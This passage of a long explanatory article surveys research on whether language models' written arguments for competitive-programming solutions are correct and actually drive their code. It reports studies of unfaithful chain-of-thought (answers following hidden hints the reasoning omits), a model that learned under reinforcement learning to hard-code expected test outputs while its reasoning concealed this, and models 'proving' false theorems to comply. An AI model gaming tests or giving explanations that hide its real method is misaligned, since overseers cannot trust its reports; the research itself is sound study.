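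The expert also graded only the method. The prompt told the models to explain why their solution is correct and how it handles all possible cases, but the expert's form has no entry for whether that explanation is valid. DeepSeek V3's AtCoder editorial would have counted as correct because its method is correct, despite the missing premise. More than 7 of the 22 could therefore have flawed proofs.

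The expert noted one omission of this kind. Both models' editorials for "Easygoing Workplace" leave out the fact that every worker's superior has a smaller number than the worker, but the expert graded both correct. In a comment on one of them, the expert explained that the solution doesn't rely on this fact, so the omission is no reason to object under the unused-premise rule.

People make some of the same mistakes. Both models proposed a wrong greedy method for "Arts and Computing Students", and so did many human teams. The official editorial mentions this and advises contestants to justify a greedy method, at least informally, or look for counterexamples before coding it.

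To go beyond one contest, Hadhoud and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro grade the editorials of all 19 models. For most models, a wrong algorithm was the most common fault. Most programs based on editorials that Gemini graded as wrong failed with Wrong Answer, but a few passed. Either those programs were better than their editorials or Gemini had misjudged the editorials. Gemini did not always agree with the human expert.

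### Separate scores for editorials, programs and tests

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) scored language models on three abilities, using 200 AtCoder problems. The models included DeepSeek V3 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

- The editorial score comes from o3-mini, which compared each model's editorial with the official one.
- The code score is the share of problems for which the model's program passed every official test.
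- The test score is the share of problems for which the model's test inputs exposed every incorrect human submission that the official tests had caught.

Models scored consistently higher on editorials than on code, typically by up to 20 percentage points, and the gap was widest on problems of medium difficulty. So models often described a correct solution but failed to program one.

We can't tell from the gap how many failed programs had a wrong editorial. Suppose a model's editorials are right on 70% of problems and its programs on 50%. The share of failed programs with a wrong editorial could then be anywhere from zero, if the programs passed on all the problems with wrong editorials, to 60%, if they failed on all of them. The model also wrote the editorial and the program in separate answers, so the editorial that o3-mini graded isn't necessarily the reasoning behind the program.

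In a second, more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models editorials to work from. As in the study of 19 models, a model's own editorials helped little, while official ones helped much more. The benefit depended on difficulty. On easy problems, the official editorials gave DeepSeek V3 and QwQ little help, so most of their failures on these problems probably came from implementation details. On harder problems, the two models did about equally well once they had the official editorial, which suggests that the difference between them had been in the analysis. If so, wrong arguments cause a larger share of failures as problems get harder.

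The models' own tests were a weak check on their programs. When a model wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed up to 40 percentage points more often than on the official tests. The difference was at most 5 points when the model supplied random inputs and a correct solution produced the outputs. This suggests that the models' expected outputs often contained the same mistake as the program, so a model's report that its code passes its own tests may rest on the same error as its argument.

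### Contest performance since spring 2025

When Zheng and colleagues published their first results in 2025, no model had solved any hard problems, which they defined as those rated above 3000. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium problems and 83.1% of the easy ones, which put it in the top 1.5% of contestants. Each model had one attempt and no tools.

That 0% is out of date. In September 2025 Google DeepMind announced that Gemini had reached gold-medal level at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a result that Hadhoud and colleagues cite. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model whose failures any of these studies sorted by cause. The error rates above describe how models failed in 2025, and much stronger models have followed.

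More attempts also raise scores. When Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini-medium ten attempts per problem instead of one, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. Greedy problems, game theory and case work were among the five topics that gained most, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a solver can often guess the answer to such problems. With ten attempts and a judge that rejects wrong programs, a model can get a program accepted without a valid argument for it.

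### Failures, all answers and confident answers

The studies measure different things, and their percentages are not interchangeable:

| Study | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Wrong methods among failed programs, compared with humans |
| Wei and colleagues | Wrong designs among all errors found in failed programs |
| Hadhoud and colleagues | Wrong methods among all editorials, and among those whose program failed |
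| Zhang and colleagues | Correct editorials and correct programs, each among all problems |

A share among failures helps a developer decide what to fix. It is less use to someone who has just read a fluent proof and doesn't yet know whether the program works. That reader needs the share of wrong arguments among all answers, which has two parts:

P(wrong argument) = P(program fails) × P(wrong argument, if it fails) + P(program passes) × P(wrong argument, if it passes)

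For the 22 editorials, this gives 10/22 × 7/10 + 12/22 × 0 = 7/22. The second term is zero because the expert graded methods, and a program that correctly implements a wrong method will usually fail. If the expert had graded proofs, the second term could have been larger.

Flawed proofs of correct programs also matter more as models improve. Suppose a model fails only 5% of problems, and 70% of those failures rest on a wrong argument. That gives flawed proofs on 3.5% of all problems. If 10% of its accepted programs also come with a flawed proof, that adds another 9.5% of all problems. Nearly three quarters of the flawed proofs would then accompany correct programs, and a study of failures would miss them.

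None of the four studies measures how often an argument is wrong when the model sounds confident. To measure this, researchers would have to record the model's confidence before they knew the verdict, and decide which text to judge it from. For example, R1's answer to the smallest-array problem sounds confident in its closing explanation but doubtful in its trace.

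## Whether the written argument guides the code

None of the seven wrong editorials in the medallist's sample came with an accepted program. The result could be the same even if the editorials had no effect on the code, because any argument that a wrong program is correct must contain an error, whether the model settled on the argument or the program first.

A model could produce an argument and a program in at least three ways. It could work out the argument and write the program from it. It could settle on a program, or at least a method, and then add an argument to support it. Or it could recognise a familiar type of problem and reproduce the usual program and explanation, with neither depending on the other.

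Suppose a problem asks for the shortest stretch that reaches a target and allows negative numbers. The model submits the two-pointer program and claims that a longer window always has a larger sum. The three accounts make different predictions about such an error:

| | If the argument is wrong | If someone corrects the argument before the model writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| The argument leads to the code | The program contains the same error | The program changes |
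| The code comes first | The program may be right or wrong | The program stays the same, and the model finds another reason for it |
| Both follow from a template | Both go wrong where the problem differs from the familiar one | The program stays the same, unless the correction makes the model recognise a different problem |

A false claim beside a wrong program is consistent with all three possibilities. Cases where the argument and the program disagree are more informative, and experiments that change only the argument are better still. Whether the argument guides the code may also vary from one problem to the next.

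### A proof before the program

In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), Jha and Jha gave two models the same 315 Codeforces problems under two prompts. One prompt allowed only code. The other told the model to write "a detailed algorithmic plan and mathematical proof" before the program. The problems covered seven categories and three levels of difficulty, and each model had one attempt per prompt.

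| Problems solved | Code only | Plan and proof first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 145 (46.0%) | 116 (36.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 196 (62.2%) | 200 (63.5%) |

Jha and Jha attribute GPT-4o's fall to "context poisoning". They say GPT-4o often invents a false justification when it has to write one, especially for greedy algorithms. Because the model gives heavy weight to the text it has just written, the false proof "appears to bind" the program to the same mistake.

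The experiment supports part of this account. GPT-4o solved 29 fewer problems when asked for a proof, which, unlike Claude's gain of four, is a larger change than chance would usually produce. The request therefore probably did make GPT-4o's programs worse. But Jha and Jha did not test whether false proofs led to wrong programs. They print none of the proofs, and they don't count the false ones or the programs that followed them. They also give no code-only result for greedy problems, so a reader can't check that GPT-4o's score fell most on them. With a proof, it solved 13 of 45 greedy problems, its lowest score in any category but only two fewer than on graph problems.

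The tests may have exaggerated the fall. Each program ran on at most three public test cases, which favour programs that try every possibility and would be too slow on full-size inputs. Jha and Jha report that GPT-4o used this brute-force approach on hard mathematics problems when it wrote only code. It solved four of 15 problems with code alone and two of 15 with a proof. If full tests would reject some of the code-only programs, the true fall is smaller.

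The length limit matters more for Claude than for GPT-4o. The plan, proof and program had to fit into 2,048 tokens, and some of Claude's answers ran out of room. Its compile errors rose from 9 to 31, while its other failures fell from 110 to 84. Some of the extra compile errors may have been in solutions that were otherwise correct, so writing a proof may have helped Claude more than the change in its total failures indicates. The limit does not explain GPT-4o's fall well, because 183 of its programs gave wrong answers with the proof, more than the 170 that failed for any reason without it.

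GPT-4o is also an older model, from May 2024, and doesn't write a long reasoning trace unless asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, shows no such fall. The problems are older than both models' training cutoffs, so GPT-4o may have seen published solutions to some of them. It may be most likely to reproduce one when asked for code alone. If so, asking for a proof could make its code worse by leading it away from the remembered solution, even if the proof contains nothing false.

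Plans can also damage programs in duller ways. Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, had one model plan and a second, specialised in code, write the program. On 164 short Python tasks, Miller counted 15 that the second model had solved alone but failed with a plan:

- In seven, the plan suggested a library function, and the coder used it without importing the library.
- In five, the plan was right but the coder introduced a bug while carrying it out.
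- In two, the planner invented edge cases.
- In one, the planner corrected a deliberate misspelling in a variable name, so the program no longer matched the task.

Only the last three involve a mistaken belief about the problem. Missing imports can't explain GPT-4o's result, because they cause runtime errors and GPT-4o had only ten. But bugs introduced while following a correct plan could explain some of its wrong answers.

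*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the argument. One model wrote the reasoning, and a second, fixed model wrote the program from it. With models from the Qwen2.5-7B family in both roles, training only the first model raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 29.5% to 36.0%. The reasoning must have caused the gain, because nothing else the second model received had changed.

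So a program can follow a written text, as it also did when experts' editorials halved GPT-5's failures. It's less clear that a model follows its own text when it writes both the text and the program. These experiments also don't show which part of the text matters. A coder that reads "use a queue of running totals, because the numbers may be negative" might use the reason or only the name of the method.

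### When the reasoning and the code disagree

In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Coding Triangle*) judged reasoning and code separately (2025). They used 341 tasks from real software projects. Of these, 230 required a single Python function and 111 required a new feature in an existing project. DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking each attempted every task, producing 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code. Tests checked whether the code was correct, and human annotators judged the reasoning.

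| | Code passed | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 185 | 56 |
| Flawed reasoning | 25 | 757 |

Of the 241 pieces of sound reasoning, 56 (23%) preceded code that failed. The paper's text gives 18.5%, which doesn't match its own counts. Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 (11.9%) followed flawed reasoning.

The totals combine two kinds of task with very different results. Sound reasoning rarely preceded failing code for single functions (12 of 182 cases), but it usually did for new features (44 of 59), which can require coordinated changes in several files. All 25 cases of flawed reasoning followed by passing code were single functions.

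Those 25 cases count against the idea that the code simply follows the argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their general knowledge to correct the errors while writing the code. Some of the flaws may also have been harmless, since the classification treats redundant steps as flaws.

The reasoning and the code agree in the other 942 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the annotators who examined failed programs could see the error messages and a reference solution. For R1's single functions, the labels match the test results exactly, with the reasoning labeled sound for all 70 programs that passed and flawed for all 160 that failed. It is possible that R1 never made a mistake in turning sound reasoning into code, but it seems more likely that the test results influenced the labels.

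The problem carries over to *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses R1's labels as part of a benchmark for automatic judges of reasoning. On the single functions, a judge could get a perfect score by running the tests and ignoring the reasoning.

"Flawed" also includes problems other than false arguments. Of the causes that the annotators identified, 53.6% were in the task description, such as an instruction to check for a software module without naming it. Contest problems are designed to avoid such gaps.

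In one example, which is closer to a dropped condition, the task was to write text to a file and create any missing directories. In its reasoning, the model checks whether the file exists, opens it, writes the text and closes it, but never creates a directory. A model would make the same mistake whether it derived its program from this reasoning or reproduced the standard steps for writing a file and described them as its reasoning.

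The researchers also told the models what was wrong with their reasoning and had them try again. Even with detailed descriptions of the errors, the pass rate on single functions rose from zero to at most 7.4%. Such a small gain might suggest that the argument doesn't control the code, but the paper doesn't report how often the models fixed their reasoning.

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower kind of agreement. Four small models wrote C++ functions from software requirements, with three to six steps of reasoning before each function. The researchers then searched the code automatically for any check on the data, such as a test for an empty value. When the prompt asked for secure code, the search found a check in 49.9% of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one, and in 16.7% of the others.

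Code is therefore more likely to contain a check when the reasoning mentions one, though the function's purpose could explain both. For example, a function meant to validate input is likely to have checks in both its reasoning and its code. The search found no check in about half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one. In one of these, the reasoning describes how to validate a web page and scan it for harmful content, and names libraries for doing so, but the function's body consists of comments and `return true`.

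The search can miss a real check, and it accepts any check, including one unrelated to the reasoning. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the 50% figure shouldn't be applied to large ones.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

A program may match its explanation even if the model didn't use that explanation to write it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful only if, among other conditions, the answer depends on the stated steps and the explanation includes every critical cause of the answer.

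Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by introducing a cause themselves. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which added a hint such as "the answer is C" to questions. The models usually chose the hinted answer, although they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the models wrote as if they had reached the answer by solving the question normally.

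The rates depend on the set-up. Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. Other researchers warn that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Looking inside the model gives more direct evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In one result, summarised by Barez and colleagues, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution seems to calculate its way to 4, but internally the model had started from 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it.

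In the other, the model added 36 and 59. Internally it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. A reader who checked that description would find a valid method of addition, but it leaves out part of what the model did.

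Similar omissions occur in code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports training a small Google model on programming tasks with visible tests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model often learned to write programs that stored the expected outputs in a table and looked them up. Such programs pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. After ordinary training, the written reasoning often read like generic debugging and did not mention the table. Other training methods made the model mention the table more often in its reasoning, but didn't necessarily stop the model from using it.

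All these cases involve a planted hint, a question about the model's own method, or training that rewarded a shortcut. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found omissions under more ordinary conditions. They chose 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, and gave them to six models. They kept only the correct answers and looked for steps that were essential to the written argument but clearly illogical. A language model screened each step with eight yes-or-no questions, and the researchers reviewed the flagged answers by hand.

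One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² = 3.5. It checked no other case before stating that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

The conclusion is true, and a proof takes only a few lines. Suppose n ≥ 3:

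- 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ is even, so b is even and bⁿ is divisible by 8.
- 2aⁿ = 4cⁿ − 3bⁿ is then divisible by 4, so a is even.
- 4cⁿ = 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ is then divisible by 8, so c is even.

Halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution, and positive integers can't be halved forever. For n = 2, a similar argument shows that all three numbers must be divisible by 3.

Claude gave none of this, so its answer must have come from something other than the proof it claimed to have. It may have guessed from the small cases or recalled the result. Recall can't explain every such shortcut, because Arcuschin and colleagues also found them on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training cutoffs. The model could probably recognise a bad step, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified this one as invalid in a separate conversation.

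Shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common with reasoning modes on. The study excluded wrong answers, so it is relevant to correct programs with flawed proofs, such as DeepSeek V3's program for the AtCoder problem, but not to failed programs.

### Hard problems and the work done in the trace

On a hard problem, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps. The written steps are then part of the computation. For example, once a model has written that a moved 2 becomes a 3, it can use the 3 later instead of working it out again.

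In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing what a model's internal activity and its text each reveal about its final answer. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the internal activity. A second language model read the text so far and reported whether it had indicated an answer.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek R1's answer at the start of the trace, well before the text indicated one. Much of the trace was therefore what the researchers call performative. On graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved along with the text. The average difference between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so the match was far from complete even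 on hard questions.

Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model's final answer is already determined. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe placed just before the model mentions a possible answer may be detecting the upcoming mention rather than the final choice.

Cutting a model's reasoning short is a way to test how much the reasoning affects the answer without using probes. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small models got only 1.5% of grade-school mathematics problems right when they had to answer before writing any steps. Accuracy rose as they wrote more steps. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) covers six reasoning models and 100 programming tasks. Removing 10–30% of the reasoning made little difference on standard tasks but significantly worsened results on hard ones.

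*The Last Word Often Wins* also reports that when the same small models read a completed chain of reasoning, they mostly copied its stated answer and did not retrace the steps. In experiments that give a model a full editorial, the model might likewise pick out the recommended algorithm and skip the proof.

Some decisions come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. They could predict the decision from the model's internal state, in some cases before it had written anything. By altering that state, they reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a similar effect on answers to questions. When the experimenters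 pushed a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support it.

Whether to call a tool is a choice between two options. Choosing a method for a hard problem is closer to that than writing the complete program is. A scheduling problem, for example, has only a few standard approaches, such as a greedy algorithm or a search through all the possibilities. A model could settle on one before it writes anything and still need a long trace to work out the details. The trace would then include computation the model needed, but its argument for the method would only justify a choice already made. None of these studies tested this for contest problems.

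Evidence that a trace guides the code also doesn't extend to the explanation that accompanies the finished program. For example, R1's closing explanation on the smallest-array problem left out the doubts in its trace.

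## Whether the argument changes when a condition changes

A reader can test whether a model understands a condition without access to the model's internal activity. The reader changes the condition so that a different method becomes correct, asks again, and compares the two answers. A model that understands the condition should change both its program and the reason it gives. Both should stay the same when only the wording of the problem changes.

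### Two sets of coins

Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible. The greedy algorithm takes the largest coin that still fits and repeats. With coins 1, 2 and 5, it always uses the fewest coins. With coins 1, 3 and 4, it fails for 6, which it pays as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses two coins.

Always taking the largest coin that fits gives the fewest coins when the denominations are 1, 2 and 5, but not when they are 1, 3 and 4. A plausible argument for the first set is that the largest coin reduces the remaining amount the most, so the fewest coins are left to pay. This argument doesn't use the specific denominations, so it applies equally to the second set, where its conclusion is false. It therefore doesn't prove the claim for the first set either.

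A valid proof for 1, 2 and 5 uses the values of the coins. A best payment never contains:

- two 1s, because a 2 can replace them
- three 2s, because 5 + 1 is shorter
- two 2s and a 1, because a 5 can replace them

The coins smaller than 5 therefore add up to at most 4, so the payment has as many 5s as will fit. The remainder is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the list above allows only one way to pay each, the greedy way.

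The same proof fails for coins of 1, 3 and 4. No single coin can replace 3 + 3, so the coins smaller than 4 in a best payment can add up to 6, and a best payment need not use as many 4s as will fit. Someone who understood the proof would notice this and switch methods, for example to a table of the best payment for every amount up to the target.

The table method is correct for both sets, so a model that submits it both times hasn't failed the test. The test is most informative when the first answer uses a method that depends on the condition. A correct second answer is weaker evidence if the changed problem is familiar, as the 1, 3, 4 example is to many students.

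### Small changes to mathematics problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) modifies 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two versions of each problem, both with only small edits to the text. The simple version changes the answer but can be solved by the same method, while the hard version requires a different method. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the 18 models tested.

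| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard changes. They may have failed to detect the changes, but the new problems also need more advanced mathematics, so a model might detect that the old method fails and still be unable to find another.

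Huang and colleagues read a sample of 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model reused the technique from the easier version or assumed that its condition still held. With only 20 answers, the 40% is compatible with a true share of about 19% to 64%.

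In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to one another. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the changed version, the three people speak in a set order. The first speaker must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that "all three people must be sitting consecutively" and answered 1/12. That statement is true, but the second speaker must also sit in the middle. This happens in a third of those arrangements, so the correct answer is 1/36. Claude had replaced the new condition with the original problem's condition, which is weaker and follows from the new one.

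Huang and colleagues repeated the question 20 times. Claude answered correctly in half the trials, and about three of the ten wrong answers had this error. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of whether the model understands the condition. Huang and colleagues also found that showing a model the original problem with its solution can mislead it on the hard version.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

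### Pairs of easy and hard programming problems

Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tested newer models on programming problems. They built 12 pairs, each with a polynomial-time problem and an NP-complete one. A polynomial-time problem has an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-complete problem. One structural change separates the two problems in a pair, as in these four:

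| Polynomial-time problem | NP-complete problem | What the fast method relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a network with 2 colours so that linked points differ | Do it with 3 colours | One point's colour determines its neighbours' colours |
| Choose as many non-overlapping time intervals as possible | Choose as many items as possible, given an arbitrary list of clashes | The interval that ends first leaves the most room |
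| Schedule jobs that all visit two machines in the same order | Let each job have its own machine order | An exchange argument about the order of the jobs |
| Send one kind of goods through a network | Send several kinds, in whole units | With one kind and whole-number capacities, some best plan uses whole units |

The interval problem is the talk-scheduling problem under another name. If the clashes are given as an arbitrary list instead of being determined by start and end times, the exchange argument no longer proves that the greedy rule is correct.

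To remove textbook wording, Sayeedi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem until a panel of four code models failed it. Automatic checks were meant to ensure that every rewrite kept the same answers. Human readers still judged 20 of 480 sampled rewrites unfaithful, and the researchers removed those. If the sample is typical, about 70 of the 2,114 statements in the final set are unfaithful.

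The 12 models tested solved 63.8% of the polynomial-time statements on average and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, solved 94.4% and 68.4%.

Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that models often recognise familiar problems rather than reason about their structure. The gap between the two classes is weak support for this, because an NP-complete problem is harder even for a solver that knows exactly what has changed. In one problem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to arrange 50 linked items in a row so that the links were as short as possible. The links did not form a tree, so the fast method for trees did not apply. DeepSeek used an exact method that works for any links, but its table needed about a quadrillion entries (2⁵⁰) and the program ran out of memory. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the model had responded correctly to the condition.

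Raising the time limit from 1 to 10 seconds raised accuracy on NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. The researchers argue from this that slowness explains few failures, but many of the failed programs could have used correct methods that were far too slow. If a program's running time doubles with each added item, ten times as long is enough for only about three more items.

Crashes are hard to interpret too. They make up 44.1% of the failed test cases on NP-complete problems, and nearly half of the crashes come from malformed or truncated code. A crash can also hide a wrong method. Llama-4-Scout's program for sending several kinds of goods crashed because a software library was missing, but its method was also wrong because it allowed fractional amounts when the problem required whole units.

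Some of the printed programs ignore a condition. In a scheduling test, one job had ten operations of one time unit each, five on each of two machines. The operations had to run in sequence, so the job takes 10 units. Mistral-Medium-3.5's program output 5, the total work on one machine, because it ignored the sequence requirement.

The experiment tests only whether the program changes with the condition. It does not test whether the argument changes, because the prompt specified that the response should contain only code.

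### The same problem in other words

The rewriting gives better evidence that models depend on familiar wording. Sayeedi and colleagues compared the percentage solved in the original wording with the percentage solved after the last rewrite:

| | Original wording | Last rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time problems | 86.0 | 56.4 |
| NP-complete problems | 61.4 | 41.9 |

In the original wording, accuracy is 24.6 points lower on the NP-complete problems than on the polynomial-time ones. Rewriting the polynomial-time problems lowers accuracy on them by 29.6 points, even though the correct method stays the same.

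Ordinary rewording would probably cause a smaller drop, since the researchers kept rewriting until models failed. Misread input formats also account for part of the drop. One rewrite mentioned a cost limit only in the story, and Gemma-3-27B's program crashed because it expected three numbers on a line that contained four.

In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) looked more closely at which conditions models miss. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 to express 11 well-known puzzles and planning problems in MiniZinc, a language in which the programmer states the conditions and other software searches for a solution. Each answer therefore shows how the model interpreted the conditions.

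Claude 4 captured all 11 problems in their original wording. No model captured more than 8 after Pellegrino and Mauro changed the setting, or more than 5 after they also added a distracting sentence. When they turned a car-production problem into one about knapsacks, all three models replaced the separate quantity required for each type with a single total, which none had done in the car version.

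The new wording may be partly responsible for the errors. A person could also read "a certain number of different knapsacks" as a total. In the distracting sentence, the company is asked to "maximise" what each knapsack can hold, and Pellegrino and Mauro marked the models wrong for treating the task as a maximisation problem. A fair test of rewording needs a problem statement that clearly keeps the original conditions.

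The same difficulty affects *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), which reworded 100 programming problems. Accuracy fell by as much as 42.1% in some cases and rose by as much as 35.3% in others. One kind of change adds a supposedly irrelevant constraint, such as "input is a palindrome", but a program may rely on that constraint. If the tests still contain inputs that aren't palindromes, a program that is correct for the new statement may fail them.

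### Proofs of false statements

A small change to a competition theorem can make it false. This allows a direct test of the argument, because any proof of the false statement must contain an error. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, made 504 such statements from 2025 competition problems. A language model proposed the changes, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined or discarded them.

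In one original theorem, a polynomial that meets several conditions has a nonreal root, while in the changed version it has no nonreal root. The polynomial x² + 1 is a counterexample to the changed version because it meets all the conditions and its roots, i and −i, are nonreal.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek V3.1 did so for 70.2%. On the problems that asked for a proof from the start, Petrov and colleagues also checked whether each model could prove the original theorem. The table gives the percentage of false versions that the model then "proved":

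| Model | Could prove the original | Could not prove the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

GPT-5 was much less likely to accept a false version of a theorem when it could prove the original, so this ability seems to offer some protection. But for about one in five of the theorems it could prove, it argued for both the true statement and the false one. For GPT-OSS-120B, being able to prove the original made almost no difference. Language models graded all these answers, and the one that sorted responses to false statements agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

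Asking a model to prove a statement suggests that the statement is true, so some of these failures may come from compliance rather than from a poor grasp of the mathematics. Telling the models to check the statement first helped, lowering DeepSeek V3.1's rate by 34.1 points. Much of the improvement came from answers that proved the original theorem instead without saying so. Such a proof may be valid, but the user never learns that the changed statement is false.

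### The dispute over understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model can define a concept correctly without being able to use it. They reason that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, and a correct definition would then be poor evidence that it can use the concept.

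"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that only f\*, among all the interpretations people have, answers correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after fake villages, if it answers the keystone correctly but its f differs from f\* on some other question.

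Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing a new example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They got about 27% of the questions on classifying examples wrong, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

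One reply is that people make the same mistakes. A student can know that a greedy algorithm needs a proof and still submit the algorithm without one, and many human teams did this on "Arts and Computing Students". Mancoridis and colleagues answer that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors found in the models. They support this with examples of the models' errors, not with results from people who took the same test.

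Another reply is that the models are partly competent. Under the formal definition, a single wrong label makes f different from f\*, so a model that is right 99% of the time is in the same category as one that can only recite. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct uses as well as the definition, and found that it predicted later success only modestly better. But they counted success as answering ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

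In another test, models produced an example and then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring 0.64 on a scale where random judgements would score 1. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.04, so its judgements nearly always agreed with its own examples. Even after defining a concept correctly, though, R1 failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Its errors look more like ordinary mistakes about a concept than like two conflicting versions of it.

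Partial competence fits the evidence better than an all-or-nothing account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled the changed seating condition in half of its attempts, so it is hard to say that it either has or lacks the concept. But Mancoridis and colleagues' practical warning still applies to correctness proofs. A model that correctly states that a greedy algorithm works only for some sets of coin values may still use it for coins worth 1, 3 and 4, where it can fail.

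### A proof that depends on its conditions

In 2026 Claude solved two problems that had been open for decades by adapting familiar techniques to new conditions, which suggests that models can do more than repeat techniques they know. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and classical methods take about n³ steps. Computer scientists had hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

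*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, with new exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model discovered the algorithm in a session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

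Both results come from a faster way to multiply certain matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. One has N rows and D columns, the other has D rows and N columns, and N is much larger than D. Their product has N² entries, but at most N²/√D of them are wanted. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D steps. The usual fast methods compute the whole product, which takes at least N² steps.

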